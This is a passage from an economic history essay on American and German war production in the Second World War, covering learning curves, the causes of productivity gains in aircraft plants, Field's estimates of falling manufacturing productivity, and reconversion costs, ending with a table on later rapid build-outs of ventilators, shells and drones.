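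The failed schemes of 1940 are the best evidence of what public money added. Tax breaks and delayed repayment offered firms a reward but left them with much of the risk, and firms responded weakly. They responded strongly once the government owned the plant. This supports Bossie and Mason's argument about finance, but their case for detailed planning is weaker because the Controlled Materials Plan arrived so late. The need for public money varied by industry. Steel companies, which could expect customers after the war, funded most of their own investment, while the government paid for most of the new aircraft plants and nearly all of the synthetic rubber industry.

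## Why output per worker rose in war plants

Public money and rationing gave war plants more machines, metal and workers, but they do not explain why an hour of work produced so much more by the end of the war. After January 1942, American airframe plants came to make about 3.5 times as many aircraft with roughly 2.5 times the hours of work and 2.5 times the floor space. Ilzetzki, who compiled these figures, puts the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) at about 35%. The later planes were much bigger, so the rise was about 250% when output is measured by weight. Weight probably exaggerates the gain, because a plane twice as heavy doesn't usually take twice the work. The industry was also unusual, since TFP across American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*.

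Whether another industry could repeat these gains quickly depends on what caused them. If a plant improves because it has made many units, it can improve sooner by making them faster. If it improves because better machines and ideas reach it from elsewhere over the years, faster production won't help much. If managers mainly change their methods when they have more orders than they can handle, a surge in orders could produce the gains sooner.

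### Wright's learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer who later headed American aircraft production, proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane at a given plant falls in a regular way as the plant builds more of them. Economists call this fall in unit cost, or in working hours per unit, a learning curve. Wright's version is

cost = aZ^(−b)

Z is the plant's experience, the total number of units it has made so far. The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost per unit falls. Each doubling of Z multiplies that cost by 2^(−b). If every doubling cuts it by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

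Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of work.

| Aircraft built so far | Hours for the latest one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 |
| 100 | 22,700 |
| 200 | 18,200 |
| 400 | 14,500 |
| 800 | 11,600 |

The second aircraft takes 20,000 fewer hours to build than the first. After the 400th, the plant has to build another 400 to cut the hours per aircraft by about 3,000. A new plant can therefore show very large percentage gains within months, while an equally well-managed mature plant shows small ones.

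In the formula, the hours needed per aircraft depend on how many the plant has built, not on time. A plant that has built 100 aircraft must build another 700 to get from 22,700 hours to 11,600. That takes 20 months at 35 aircraft a month and 10 months at 70. Faster production shortens the wait, but the plant still has to build the same 700 aircraft, and the government has to pay for the more expensive early ones sooner.

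Even that saving in time depends on where the extra output comes from, because Wright's rule described one model at one plant. If a government doubles output by opening a second plant, and none of the first plant's experience is passed on, the second plant starts again at 100,000 hours and neither plant reaches low costs any earlier.

### Experience and the passage of time

It is usually hard to tell whether costs fell because a firm made more units or because time passed. When output grows at a steady rate, the logarithm of cumulative output rises nearly linearly with time, so the two explanations fit the data about equally well. Falling costs can also raise output, because customers buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

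Wartime production helps separate the effect of experience from that of time, because output of many weapons rose sharply and then fell as military needs changed. The armed forces also bought weapons mainly because they needed them, rather than because of their price. Lafond and colleagues quote a War Department review board that held in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". One of their examples is an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours needed to make each car kept falling.

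The three economists assembled three sets of data. The first contains 152 series of working hours per unit: 124 for aircraft, five for ships and 23 for Ford products, mostly vehicles. The second gives two unit costs for each of 523 military products, one from early in the war and one from late in the war. Diana Greenwald, one of the economists, found these costs in a formerly secret handbook in the National Archives. The third consists of price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department.

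They then estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with a time trend, a steady monthly fall that occurs regardless of how much a plant produces. The table shows the effect of doubling experience, calculated from their coefficients.

| Data | Average fall per month | Fall per doubling of experience, apart from the trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
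|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

The published 2022 article concludes that experience and outside technical progress mattered in "roughly similar proportions". That is a fair average of the three results, but experience accounts for two-thirds of the fall in hours per unit and well under half of the fall in unit costs. Hours fell much faster than costs partly because most of the hours series come from aircraft plants, which improved unusually quickly. Plants also gave each worker more machinery, which saves labour without saving as much money.

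The split between experience and the time trend is not very precise either. In the series on hours, the estimated trend was 2.2% a month when Lafond and colleagues compared monthly changes, their preferred method, but only 0.4% when they compared levels. For costs and prices, they had to guess how much experience firms had before the war. For aircraft they assumed a fifth of wartime output, since American firms had built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. Other plausible guesses often gave the trend a larger share, up to about 70%. When they allowed each War Department branch its own trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared. There is strong evidence that experience reduced working hours, but considerably weaker evidence that it reduced total cost.

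### What faster production can shorten

A single equation combines the two influences:

log c = k − b log Z − gt

Here c is the cost or hours per unit, k is a constant, t is time in months, and g is the monthly fall in c that comes without added experience. Faster output makes Z larger at any given date but has no effect on t, so producing more can speed up only the part of the fall that comes from experience.

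The following calculation is an illustration, not one of Lafond and colleagues' results, but its values (b = 0.22 and g = 0.022) are close to their estimates for hours. Suppose a plant has made 100 units and its managers want to halve the hours per unit.

| Output per month | Months needed with the time trend | Months needed from experience alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.0 | 45 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 22 |
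| 500 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

With the time trend included, doubling output cuts the wait for a given improvement from 12 months to 8.7, or by about 27%, and making ten times as many units cuts it by 73%. If only experience mattered, the cuts would be 50% and 90%. The trend makes the cuts smaller because part of the improvement comes with time, however much the plant produces.

The estimated reductions in unit cost are even smaller. A plant that makes twice as much from the start has twice the experience at every later date, but on those estimates this lowers its unit cost by only 4%. A forecaster who relied on wartime labour figures to apply a 20% learning curve to a product's whole cost would overstate how much a surge in production can reduce that cost.

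The trend in hours per unit was a fall of 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year, which is far faster than productivity normally grows in peacetime. It probably includes effects of the war itself, such as new machines that the government paid for, methods that spread between firms and a steadier supply of metal after 1942. Lafond and colleagues added total war spending to their equations to test whether firms learned from one another's production, but the results were inconsistent and rarely significant. Because g may have been high as a result of the war, another emergency might raise it again, and so large a g is not a safe assumption for an industry in normal times.

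### Did the orders make plants more productive?

Lafond and colleagues' method assumes that demand didn't depend on cost. That assumption is more plausible for whole classes of weapon than for single plants, because officials who needed bombers quickly had good reason to order them from the plant that built them best. Lafond and colleagues concede that a supplier who did well could expect further orders.

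Ilzetzki found signs of this problem. Production lines that had built the most aircraft by May 1945 had already been more productive sixteen months earlier. In a standard learning-curve regression, the lines with more experience had also been more productive throughout the previous year. Some of what earlier economists took for learning may therefore have been good plants getting more orders. Commenting on an early draft of the study in *Discussion*, Chodorow-Reich (2021) notes that economies rarely run so short of labour, so there are few other episodes on which to test the idea.

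Ilzetzki's estimates use monthly reports that every aircraft maker had to send to the Army's air arm. Each plant reported the hours of work that went into the last aircraft it delivered that month, including work on sections made elsewhere. It also reported its shifts and, each quarter, the floor space it used. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models.

To separate the effect of orders from the quality of the plant, Ilzetzki used an instrument, something that changes a plant's orders without otherwise affecting its efficiency. In August 1943 the Army lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent to Schweinfurt, beyond the range of their fighter escorts. Losses like these persuaded the Army that bombers needed escorts all the way, and demand for fighters rose. A fighter plant would then get more orders whether or not it was well run. He therefore predicted each line's output from what all the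 other plants making the same broad type of aircraft produced that month, and used only the predicted part. He compared each line with its own past and with other lines in the same month.

In the published results, a 1% increase in demand for a production line's aircraft raised both the line's TFP and its output per hour by about 0.5% a year later. The effect on TFP is slightly larger when Ilzetzki controls for spending on equipment, and falls to about 0.4% when he controls for how many aircraft the line had already built. So equipment purchases and production experience do not fully explain the gains.

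The result depends heavily on the instrument, without which the same regression shows almost no effect of demand on TFP. This is awkward, because if officials simply favoured the best plants, the plain correlation should be too large. In an earlier draft, Ilzetzki suggests that officials also steered orders towards towns with spare workers, which may have directed orders to less productive plants. This is plausible, since the government did try to relieve crowded labour markets, but it means that older estimates could be biased in either direction.

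The estimate could also be biased if methods spread among plants making the same type of aircraft, because productivity at one bomber plant would then rise with output at the others even if its own orders had no effect. The estimate holds up when he allows for productivity growth at those other plants. But because it compares plants with one another, it doesn't measure the effect of raising orders everywhere at once. In that case the plants might copy each other's improvements, but they would also compete for the same machinists.

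### Plants near their limits

Ilzetzki called his explanation "learning by necessity". He expected productivity to rise most in plants with high capacity utilisation. He measured utilisation as the work a plant did as a share of what it would have done if its Monday morning shift, always the busiest, had run around the clock. The median plant reached 52% at the end of 1942, compared with about 35% before and after the war. Utilisation then fell while output per hour rose sharply, which suggests that plants were replacing extra shifts with better methods.

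A 1% increase in demand raised total factor productivity by about 0.27% in plants that began the war with below-median utilisation, and by about 0.5% in plants that began above the median.

As an invented example, suppose a plant needs 10,000 hours of work for each aircraft. Its workers supply 400,000 hours a month at $1 an hour, and overtime beyond that costs $1.50 an hour. A new layout would save a tenth of the work but cost $50,000 a month. At 30 aircraft a month, the layout saves 30,000 ordinary hours, worth $30,000, which is less than it costs. At 50 aircraft a month, it saves 50,000 hours of overtime, worth $75,000, which is more than it costs. The managers might have known about the layout for years without any reason to adopt it until output rose.

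Physical shortages probably did more to raise output per worker than the wish to save money. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government would have kept most of that $75,000, which weakened the plant's incentive to cut costs. But plants short of workers could not always buy more hours of labour at any price. A manager who had promised 50 aircraft and could hire enough people for only 45 needed the new layout to meet the schedule, whoever kept the savings.

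The difference between busy and less busy plants is also less certain than the average effect. The busy plants averaged about eleven years old and the others about five, so their managers may have had more practice in reorganising work. Ilzetzki still finds a gap after allowing for age, but the instrument is weak in that test. When he uses each plant's utilisation a year earlier instead of its level at the start of the war, the estimate for TFP is too imprecise to show any difference. Between January 1943 and January 1945, output per hour grew at least as fast in the less busy plants as in the busy ones. Ilzetzki claims only that a given increase in orders had more effect where capacity was already tight.

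### What managers changed

Most of the methods already existed. Aircraft firms had avoided the carmakers' production lines because the tooling cost too much for the few planes they sold in peacetime. During the war, according to a postwar study of the industry quoted by Ilzetzki, firms arranged their machines in the order of the work, so that parts no longer travelled back and forth across the factory. Clerks scheduled thousands of parts to arrive as the assembly lines needed them. Managers balanced the lines so that the plant didn't make wings faster than it could use them.

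Some of the gain therefore came from large orders that made known methods worthwhile, not from long experience of building aircraft. That part can come quickly, but only in an industry where a better method is already known and not yet in use. Ilzetzki concedes that aircraft making may have been about to make this change anyway, but notes that wartime learning curves were about as steep for ships and trucks, which were more mature industries. Nobody has tested whether those industries also learned more when they were short of capacity, and Thompson found that some of the apparent learning in the Liberty shipyards came from new equipment.

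North American's bomber plant at Kansas City shows how much a change in management could raise output. In 1943 a new plant manager, Harold Raynor, divided the B-25 into five main sections and broke each into smaller assemblies that separate teams could build. Absence was also a problem, at 8.2% in January 1943. Managers gave war bonds to the workers with the best attendance and replaced a six-day week of ten-hour shifts with a schedule that gave each worker an extra day off. By 1945 the absence rate had fallen to 3.2%. Output per hour nearly tripled between early 1943 and mid-1945, though some of the gain came from equipment, because capital per worker nearly doubled over the same period.

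Output per hour at Bell's Marietta plant rose sevenfold from the start of large-scale production in early 1944 to the end of the war, while capital per worker fell by more than half, so more machinery can't explain the rise. But Marietta was a new plant at the steepest part of its learning curve, and a new plant's gains look large when they are measured from its worst months.

Aircraft firms also moved work out of their crowded main plants. After Pearl Harbor, the share of the median airframe plant's hours worked at outside feeder plants rose from about 10% to 30%. Many feeder plants were small shops in suburbs and country towns, where people who could not or would not move to a big city could build wingtips or similar parts. Trucks brought in the pieces and took the finished sections back. This worked only because accurate tooling made parts from different places fit together. It also gave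 managers much more to co-ordinate, and before 1940 the aircraft makers had thought it not worth the trouble.

### Who learned at Boeing

Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle is the best-studied case of learning without experienced workers. Output per hour there rose by 240% between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, while capital per worker rose by 60%. Kazuhiro Mishina's study of the plant, *Learning by New Experiences* (1999), helped to inspire the idea of learning by necessity.

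After February 1942 Boeing could not expand its production workforce, which stayed at around 17,000 because people left at least as fast as the company hired them. The workforce also became less skilled, as craftsmen who had built the early B-17s joined the forces or became supervisors and newcomers replaced them. Many of the newcomers were women who had worked in a factory for only a year or two when the plant set its records. Mishina concluded that the workers could not have done most of the learning. He credited the managers, who reorganised the flow of parts, wrote better procedures and gave workers illustrations and templates that made mistakes less likely.

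Mishina also found that productivity stopped rising once the plant cut its output, although its experience was still growing. This is a serious problem for Wright's formula, in which every additional aircraft should reduce the cost of the next. Mishina thought the plant improved when it had to make more than ever before, which he called "learning by stretching". Lafond and colleagues report that his finding does not generalise to their data, and Ford's armoured car is a clear counterexample.

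Both accounts could be correct for the products they cover. Boeing's improvements came largely from reorganising a crowded factory, and managers had less reason to continue once the crowding eased. Ford's armoured car was still fairly new when monthly output fell, so its makers may have had many simple faults left to fix. The larger body of data supports some lasting effect of experience, but Boeing's plant, one of the best documented, shows that the effect can stop once pressure on the factory eases.

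### Germany and the role of urgency

Germany offers a test of whether a crisis speeds up this kind of learning. Late in 1941 the German army failed to take Moscow and the United States entered the war. Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, and by July 1944 the official index of arms production had more than tripled. Historians have often credited Speer's reforms for the increase, arguing that defeat forced a wasteful system to change. Speer cut the number of weapon types, made firms share their methods and replaced contracts that paid costs plus a percentage with fixed-price contracts.

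Scherner and Streb, in *Was armament minister Albert Speer really responsible for the German “armament miracle”?*, checked this account against the annual audits of six aircraft firms and found that the most important changes had come earlier. The air ministry had adopted fixed prices in 1937, after complaints that firms were padding labour costs to raise their profits. In 1938 it had chosen the Ju 88 as one of its main bombers and told firms to concentrate on a few types.

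The labour needed to build each Ju 88 fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to 15,317 in August 1941, six months before Speer took office. It rose twice in that period, when two inexperienced firms joined the programme and when a new version of the bomber went into production. By about September 1943 Junkers, the designer and largest producer, needed only some 7,000 hours, though this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, which are averages for three firms. The hours appear to have halved about every eight months before Speer and to have taken around two years to halve again after that. This is the pattern expected from an ordinary learning curve, with no sign of an acceleration in 1942.

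The index also makes Speer's record look better than it was, because his ministry measured growth from the first two months of 1942, when output was unusually low. Firms were also adding capacity. At Junkers, fixed assets grew by 23% a year between 1939 and 1943 and the number of production workers by 18%. A growing share of the workers were foreign civilians, many of them forced to work, and prisoners.

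As at Boeing, workers at Junkers came and went too fast for their growing experience to explain the gains. In each year from 1939 to 1942, about 40% of the firm's employees had joined that year. The auditors attributed its savings in labour mostly to assembly lines and better production methods. At Siebel, a smaller firm, the average number of workers needed for final assembly of one Ju 88 fell from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943, again because of assembly lines.

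Total cost fell much less than labour, as in the American data. Between the accounting years 1940/41 and 1942/43, Junkers cut the labour cost of a Ju 88 by about 60% but its total cost by only 33%, because materials made up most of the total.

Scherner and Streb think fixed prices encouraged managers to improve their methods, since a firm could keep part of what it saved until officials next revised the price. In 1942 the German aircraft maker Siebel cut the labour cost of a set of wings by about a quarter, while officials assumed the firm had little left to learn. But the type of contract can't have been decisive, because American aircraft firms made similar gains under contracts that repaid their costs. Both countries placed large orders for a single design.

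Heinkel's plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, switched from building one bomber to making wings for the Ju 88, and then in 1942/43 to building another bomber, the He 177. Its sales per worker fell by about 25% that year. The change of product wasn't the only cause, because the firm was also bringing in large numbers of concentration camp prisoners, who made up more than half of its production workers by March 1944. Still, of the five firms with usable figures, Heinkel was the only one that repeatedly had to start again on a new product, and the only one whose sales per worker did not rise.

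The audits show that a much worse military position, a forceful new minister and a burst of reforms produced no visible jump in how fast these firms learned. Urgency may still have helped, because the firms were already under pressure while they improved. Junkers began making the Ju 88 in February 1939, seven months before the war, but the fall in hours from that October onwards came in wartime. The gains of 1942 and 1943 at these firms owed more to having chosen a bomber in 1938 and kept building it than to these changes. Scherner and Streb caution that aircraft may not be typical of German war industry.

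## What the speed cost

Although people in individual war plants were learning quickly, American manufacturing as a whole became less productive. Field estimates that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941. His article *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* puts the fall between 1941 and 1945 at 5.1% a year. At those rates, the same labour and capital produced nearly a fifth less in 1945 than in 1941, and about 9% less in 1948, though not all of that loss came from haste.

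### How Field measured productivity

Field measured output as manufacturers' value added, which is roughly their sales minus the materials they bought, adjusted for inflation using the prices of consumer goods. He measured labour by combining the number of full-time workers with their weekly hours. For capital, he added government-owned plant and machinery to the private stock, which raised the total by 8% in 1941, 50% in 1944 and 32% in 1948.

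Between 1941 and 1948 output grew by 1.98% a year and labour by 1.94%, as Field calculated in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018). Capital, by his later estimate, grew by 6.75%. With his usual weights, TFP growth was:

1.98 − (0.3 × 6.75 + 0.7 × 1.94) = −1.40% a year

The 2018 paper counted only private capital, which grew by 3.9% a year, and so found that TFP fell by just 0.55% a year. The whole difference between the two estimates comes from including the government's plants. Field himself says that a large fraction of that investment had little value after the war. A factory that nobody needed in 1948 lowers measured TFP because the country had bought the wrong capital, even if managers and workers were as good at their jobs as before. Field thinks his figures probably understate the growth of capital, because wartime equipment was newer and shorter-lived, so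 each dollar of it contributed more to production each year.

The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but productivity certainly stagnated. Output per hour, which doesn't depend on any estimate of capital, grew by only 0.04% a year over those seven years, compared with 3.2% a year from 1929 to 1941.

Field trusts the comparison between 1941 and 1948 most because both were, economically, peacetime years. The United States had done little of its war spending by Pearl Harbor and had largely demobilised by 1948. In 1944, about 40% of manufacturing output was munitions, which had no ordinary market price. The two years aren't a perfect match, since unemployment was 9.9% in 1941 and 3.8% in 1948. But productivity is usually lower when the economy is slack, so correcting for this would make the decline in productivity larger.

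The average fall in total factor productivity (TFP) of 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945 is a poor measure of how much conversion reduced productivity, because nearly half of the decline came in the last year, as the war programme was ending. TFP fell by 3.7% a year up to 1944, so it must have fallen by about 9% in the final year to bring the average to 5.1%. Field attributes part of that final drop to demobilisation.

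### Why productivity fell

Field's main explanation is that manufacturers had to switch suddenly from familiar products to unfamiliar ones. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, compares this to Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A in 1927. Ford had to retool its whole production line, and its output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. It recovered quickly and had sold a million Model As by February 1929. In 1942, much of American manufacturing went through a similar change at the same time.

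According to Field, as quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, productivity dropped sharply in 1942 amid the chaos of changing products. Learning helped in 1943, but not enough to make up for that drop. A second round of major product changes brought another decline in 1944.

Shortages and hoarding made the losses worse. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), Field rejects the idea that industry worked around the clock after Pearl Harbor, and adds that by mid-1943 firms were short of workers as well as materials. Idle machines and paid workers waiting for parts still count as inputs, so every stoppage lowered total factor productivity.

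Enemy action also caused some of the losses. On top of the rubber shortage, German submarines stopped the 250 tankers that carried oil from Texas and Louisiana to the east coast, which used about 40% of the country's supply. Nobody has a reliable way to separate these losses from those caused by switching products. The distinction matters for AI because a rapid build-out of robot factories would involve the same kind of retooling but not necessarily a blockade.

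Other military build-ups suggest that retooling alone hurts productivity. Field cites Ramey and Shapiro's study of the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era expansions, which found that manufacturing productivity suffered in the first years after military spending jumped. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also concluded in 1946 that output per hour in American manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914.

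### A factory that changes bombers

Productivity can rise in every war plant and still fall overall. Suppose, for example, that a plant's workers work 600,000 hours a month. The plant builds bomber A for a year, retools for two months, and then builds the larger bomber B for a year. The last two columns convert its output into bomber As, first counting each B as two As, then as three.

| Month | Product | Hours per bomber | Bombers a month | Output if B = 2 As | Output if B = 3 As |
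|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | A | 15,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 12 | A | 12,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 13–14 | Retooling | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | B | 60,000 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | B | 40,000 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 26 | B | 30,000 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The plant improves the whole time it is building aircraft, cutting the hours needed for each bomber A by 40% and for each bomber B by half. But if a B is worth two As, the plant's output in month 26 is equivalent to 40 As, down from 50 in month 12, for the same hours of work. It has also paid for 1.2 million hours during which it delivered nothing. The plant would exceed its month 12 output if it built bomber B for long enough, but by then the war might be over or the Army might want bomber C.

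The productivity decline Field found is compatible with Ilzetzki's finding that rising orders made aircraft production lines more productive, because Ilzetzki followed individual lines, whereas Field's totals include the retooling, the stoppages and all the factories that never made an aircraft. Even at their peak in 1944, aircraft, ships and other transport equipment apart from cars made up only 20.7% of manufacturing output. Some of the famous gains were also in output per worker, and these can disappear when measured as TFP, which accounts for new machinery, as Thompson found at the Calship yard.

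### Valuing a B-29 in B-24s

In the example, output per hour falls by 20% between months 12 and 26 if a bomber B is worth two As, but rises by 20% if it is worth three. Economists who study wartime productivity also have to decide how much one real bomber is worth relative to another. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24 on average, but it flew further, carried more bombs, and had a pressurised cabin and a computer that helped aim its guns.

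If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, its higher price was entirely for a better aircraft. If it was worth only two, the quality-adjusted price of heavy bombers rose by half, and output and productivity were lower than they appear.

Statisticians have ways to account for quality improvements in consumer goods. When a new car model comes out, they ask the manufacturer how much its new features added to the cost. For computers, they estimate what buyers pay for each improvement. Field argues that neither method would work for the B-24 and B-29 bombers, because the government was the only buyer. The bombers' relative military usefulness also depended on the mission. No number of B-24s could replace a B-29 for a raid on Japan beyond the B-24's range, but three B-24s might have been worth more than one B-29 on a short raid.

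During the war, Commerce Department officials lacked the data to measure munitions prices, so they assumed that prices were flat. Simon Kuznets was among the economists who doubted such assumptions at the time. A price index that the government developed decades later shows munitions prices falling, which raises the estimate of wartime output growth. Using the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production to measure productivity would be circular, because by 1944 more than half of the index was calculated from hours worked, marked up by an assumed rise in productivity.

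Field accepts that his year-by-year wartime figures are less certain for these reasons, though he thinks they fit the accounts of shortages and stoppages. The bombers hardly affect the comparison between 1941 and 1948, because aircraft and ships were a small part of manufacturing in both years.

### Gordon's case for the war

The economist Robert Gordon takes nearly the opposite view in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that the war permanently raised American productivity and helped cause the fast growth of the following decades. According to Modica's summary of the reasoning in *Productivity and progress* (2017), labour shortages and rising wages forced firms to innovate, and the government paid for new factories. Gordon thinks firms kept what they had learned because, in his words, "People do not forget."

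Gordon's main statistical evidence is that total factor productivity in the whole economy grew by about 3.4% a year in the 1940s, compared with 1.8% in the 1930s. Field objects that these figures run from one census year to the next, and 1940 was a bad year to measure from because unemployment was still close to 15%. Some of the growth that Gordon credits to the war was therefore recovery from the Depression. Field measures from 1929 to 1941 and from 1941 to 1948 instead.

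| Economy-wide TFP growth, % a year | 1930s | 1940s |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon, between census years | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Field, 1929–41 and 1941–48 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Field, also correcting for unemployment in 1941 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Field, also using Gordon's changes to capital | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Most of Gordon's apparent wartime surge disappears when the comparison starts in better years. Field's stronger claim, that the war slowed economy-wide growth, depends on correcting for unemployment, using his estimate that each percentage-point fall in unemployment adds about one point to TFP growth. Without that correction, growth rates in the two periods are almost the same. A 2019 version of his paper, discussed in Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth*, put the rates at about 3% and 2%.

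The growth of the 1940s is also hard to credit to war production, because little of it came from the industries that made war goods. The biggest contributions came from shops and wholesalers, railways, and electricity and gas companies, which received little new capital during the war. If Gordon were right about what people learned in war plants, manufacturing should have been among the biggest contributors.

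Gordon remains unconvinced, and Field probably overstates the loss. Field assumes that without the war, manufacturing TFP would have kept growing at its 1930s pace, which would have made it about 36% higher in 1948 than it actually was. But TFP growth had already slowed from 5.1% a year in the 1920s to about 3% in the 1930s, and it averaged 1.5% from 1949 to 1973. If TFP had grown at 1.5% a year from 1941, it would have been about 22% higher in 1948 than it was, which is still a large loss.

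### Whether the learning lasted

Field thinks firms learned a lot about how to build a particular aircraft, a moderate amount about how to build aircraft in huge numbers, and almost nothing about how to run any factory better, which is the only one of the three that would have helped a maker of refrigerators.

Most of the first kind lost its value almost immediately. The United States built more than 5,000 each of 21 wartime aircraft types, but by the end of 1945 it had stopped making nearly all the bombers and fighters among them. Mass production was rarely useful again, even within the aircraft industry. The country built 18,482 B-24s but only 742 B-52s, the main heavy bomber of the following decades. Transport equipment other than cars, including aircraft and ships, fell from a fifth of manufacturing output in 1944 to 2.7% in 1948, barely above its 1941 share. Field therefore argues that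 the war would have been a detour for long-run growth even if war plants as a group had become more efficient.

Rockoff suggests that the war might have left behind a general confidence. His father, a chemist who worked on synthetic rubber and advised the War Production Board, filed more successful patents after the war than before it, though none seemed to draw on anything he had learned in wartime. Rockoff thinks wartime success may have made engineers bolder and managers more willing to pay for research. This is plausible but nearly impossible to test, and his father probably filed more patents mainly because his company had grown. Field replies that victory may also have made American leaders overconfident, and mentions the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam.

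American war plants lost much of the value of their experience because their only large customer stopped buying. Robot makers in a fast build-out would keep more of that value if the same robots stayed in demand for years. They would lose some of it if their designs changed every year, though less if most of the parts and tooling carried over.

### What civilians went without

American civilians gave up less consumption than people often suppose. The blog post *Guns and Ice Cream*, which draws on Rockoff's research, reports that real consumption per person was 5% higher in 1944 than in 1940. People ate more meat (154 pounds each, compared with 142) and bought about 5% more shoes a year than in 1941, although the government rationed both. They ate less butter and more ice cream.

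The government needed rationing mainly because incomes had risen so much. Civilians earned 170% more in wages and salaries in 1944 than in 1940, but there was little more to buy. Price controls held prices down, and rationing shared out goods that would otherwise have run out at those prices. When the controls ended, prices rose quickly. The money firms had set aside, based on the old prices, was no longer enough to replace worn-out machines, some of which had been running two or three shifts a day.

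Price controls also make the consumption figures less reliable. A shopper who paid the legal price for worse shoes in effect paid more, and an index that missed this would overstate consumption. Rockoff's preferred estimate allows for more inflation than the official one, but still shows a modest rise in consumption per person from 1940 to 1944.

The size of the sacrifice depends on the starting year. Measured from 1939, total civilian output, which includes housing and business investment, fell by less than 4% of prewar GDP. A reader of the blog post objected that, measured from 1941, it was 18% lower in 1943 and 15% lower in 1944. Civilian output had been growing fast until 1941, so that year is the better baseline for judging what the war took away. The comparison with 1939 is more useful for understanding why many Americans felt well off, since they remembered the Depression.

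The war cut civilian investment much more than consumption, to about a third of its prewar level in 1943 and 1944. Builders started 619,500 private homes in 1941 and 138,700 in 1944. The stock of roads, bridges, water systems and similar public works grew by 4.17% a year from 1929 to 1941, but by only 0.15% a year from 1941 to 1948. The government banned television set production from April 1942 to August 1945, which delayed the new industry by years. These things were easier to cut than food because people could go without them for a while, but the country ended up with fewer houses and roads than it would otherwise have had.

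### Injuries and limits on workers

Injury and death rates rose sharply in manufacturing and on the railways, according to Field. People in both industries also worked more hours, so the number of accidents rose even faster than the rates. Enemy action, rather than the pace of production, killed the 8,651 American merchant seamen who died when their ships sank.

Workers also lost some of their freedom to bargain and to change jobs. Most American unions promised after Pearl Harbor not to strike, and in 1943 Congress gave the president power to seize plants where a strike threatened war production. The government took over plants where labour disputes or other problems put output at risk, sometimes using armed soldiers. In 1943 the War Manpower Commission also began to require many workers in essential industries to get a release before another employer could hire them. Officials debated drafting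 people into factories but never did.

These limits probably did less for output than the money and the bans on civilian goods. Workers could still quit, as many did at Willow Run. But the power to freeze wages and seize plants helped the government keep production going in a way no company could copy.

### The cost of converting back

The Depression did not return when war orders stopped, although, according to a textbook quoted by the Independent Institute, many economists had expected it to. Civilian output rose by a third in 1946 alone. But changing products a second time disrupted manufacturers again, and by 1948 their total factor productivity had only partly recovered.

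Converting back was expensive partly because the first conversion had destroyed much equipment. In 1942 carmakers had sent half-finished parts and many of their specialised tools and dies to be melted down. In 1945 most of the single-purpose machine tools that had replaced them were scrapped too. Removing them often cost more than the metal was worth, but carmakers and other firms needed the floor space.

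The government's stock of surplus goods grew from about $2 billion in early 1945 to $14.4 billion in mid-1946. Crews flew tens of thousands of aircraft to bases in Arizona, where workers removed the engines, cut up the airframes and melted them into aluminium ingots. Some had come straight from the factory. The Army could have sold its surplus trucks and jeeps to civilians, but carmakers lobbied against bringing them home from overseas because they would have competed with new vehicles.

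The government sold many of its plants for a fraction of what they had cost. Critics called the sales a gift to big contractors. Field thinks the prices were generally reasonable, since there was often only one bidder and the plants were not well suited to peacetime work. Planners had spread some plants around the country, and spread out the buildings within a single site, to protect them from bombing. That made the plants less efficient to run.

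Other plants stayed useful after the war. *Guns and Ice Cream* quotes an estimate that plant and equipment built by the government during the war made up about a quarter of private manufacturing capital in the late 1940s. In 1947 such plants produced about half of the country's aluminium and all of its synthetic rubber. They needed little or no conversion because civilians also wanted these materials, whereas the jigs for one bomber model became scrap when the orders ended.

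## Later attempts to expand industry quickly

In the 1940s, American factories bought most of their metal and parts from domestic suppliers, which the government could direct. Modern manufacturers often depend on a few specialised plants, some of them abroad, so the time industry took to adjust during the war may no longer be a good guide. Four later attempts to raise output quickly offer a rough test: ventilators in 2020, artillery shells and Ukrainian drones since 2022, and data centres for AI. Governments drove the first three, while the pressure to build data centres is mainly commercial.

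| | Starting output | Target | Decision | Output reached | Main bottleneck | Who bore the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilators (General Motors) | About 200 a month | 30,000 in total | March 2020 | 30,000 by the end of August 2020 | Parts | The US government |
| American shells | 14,000 a month | 100,000 a month by October 2025 | 2022 | 36,000 a month in March 2026 | Steel shell bodies | Mostly the Army |
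| European shells | At most about 330,000 a year | 2 million a year | May 2023 | Over 2 million a year by February 2026, by official accounts | Explosives and propellants | Governments and firms |
| Ukrainian drones (small attack types) | About 20,000 a month | A million in 2024 | December 2023 | About 200,000 a month in January 2025 | Imported parts, then money | Small firms, the state and donors |
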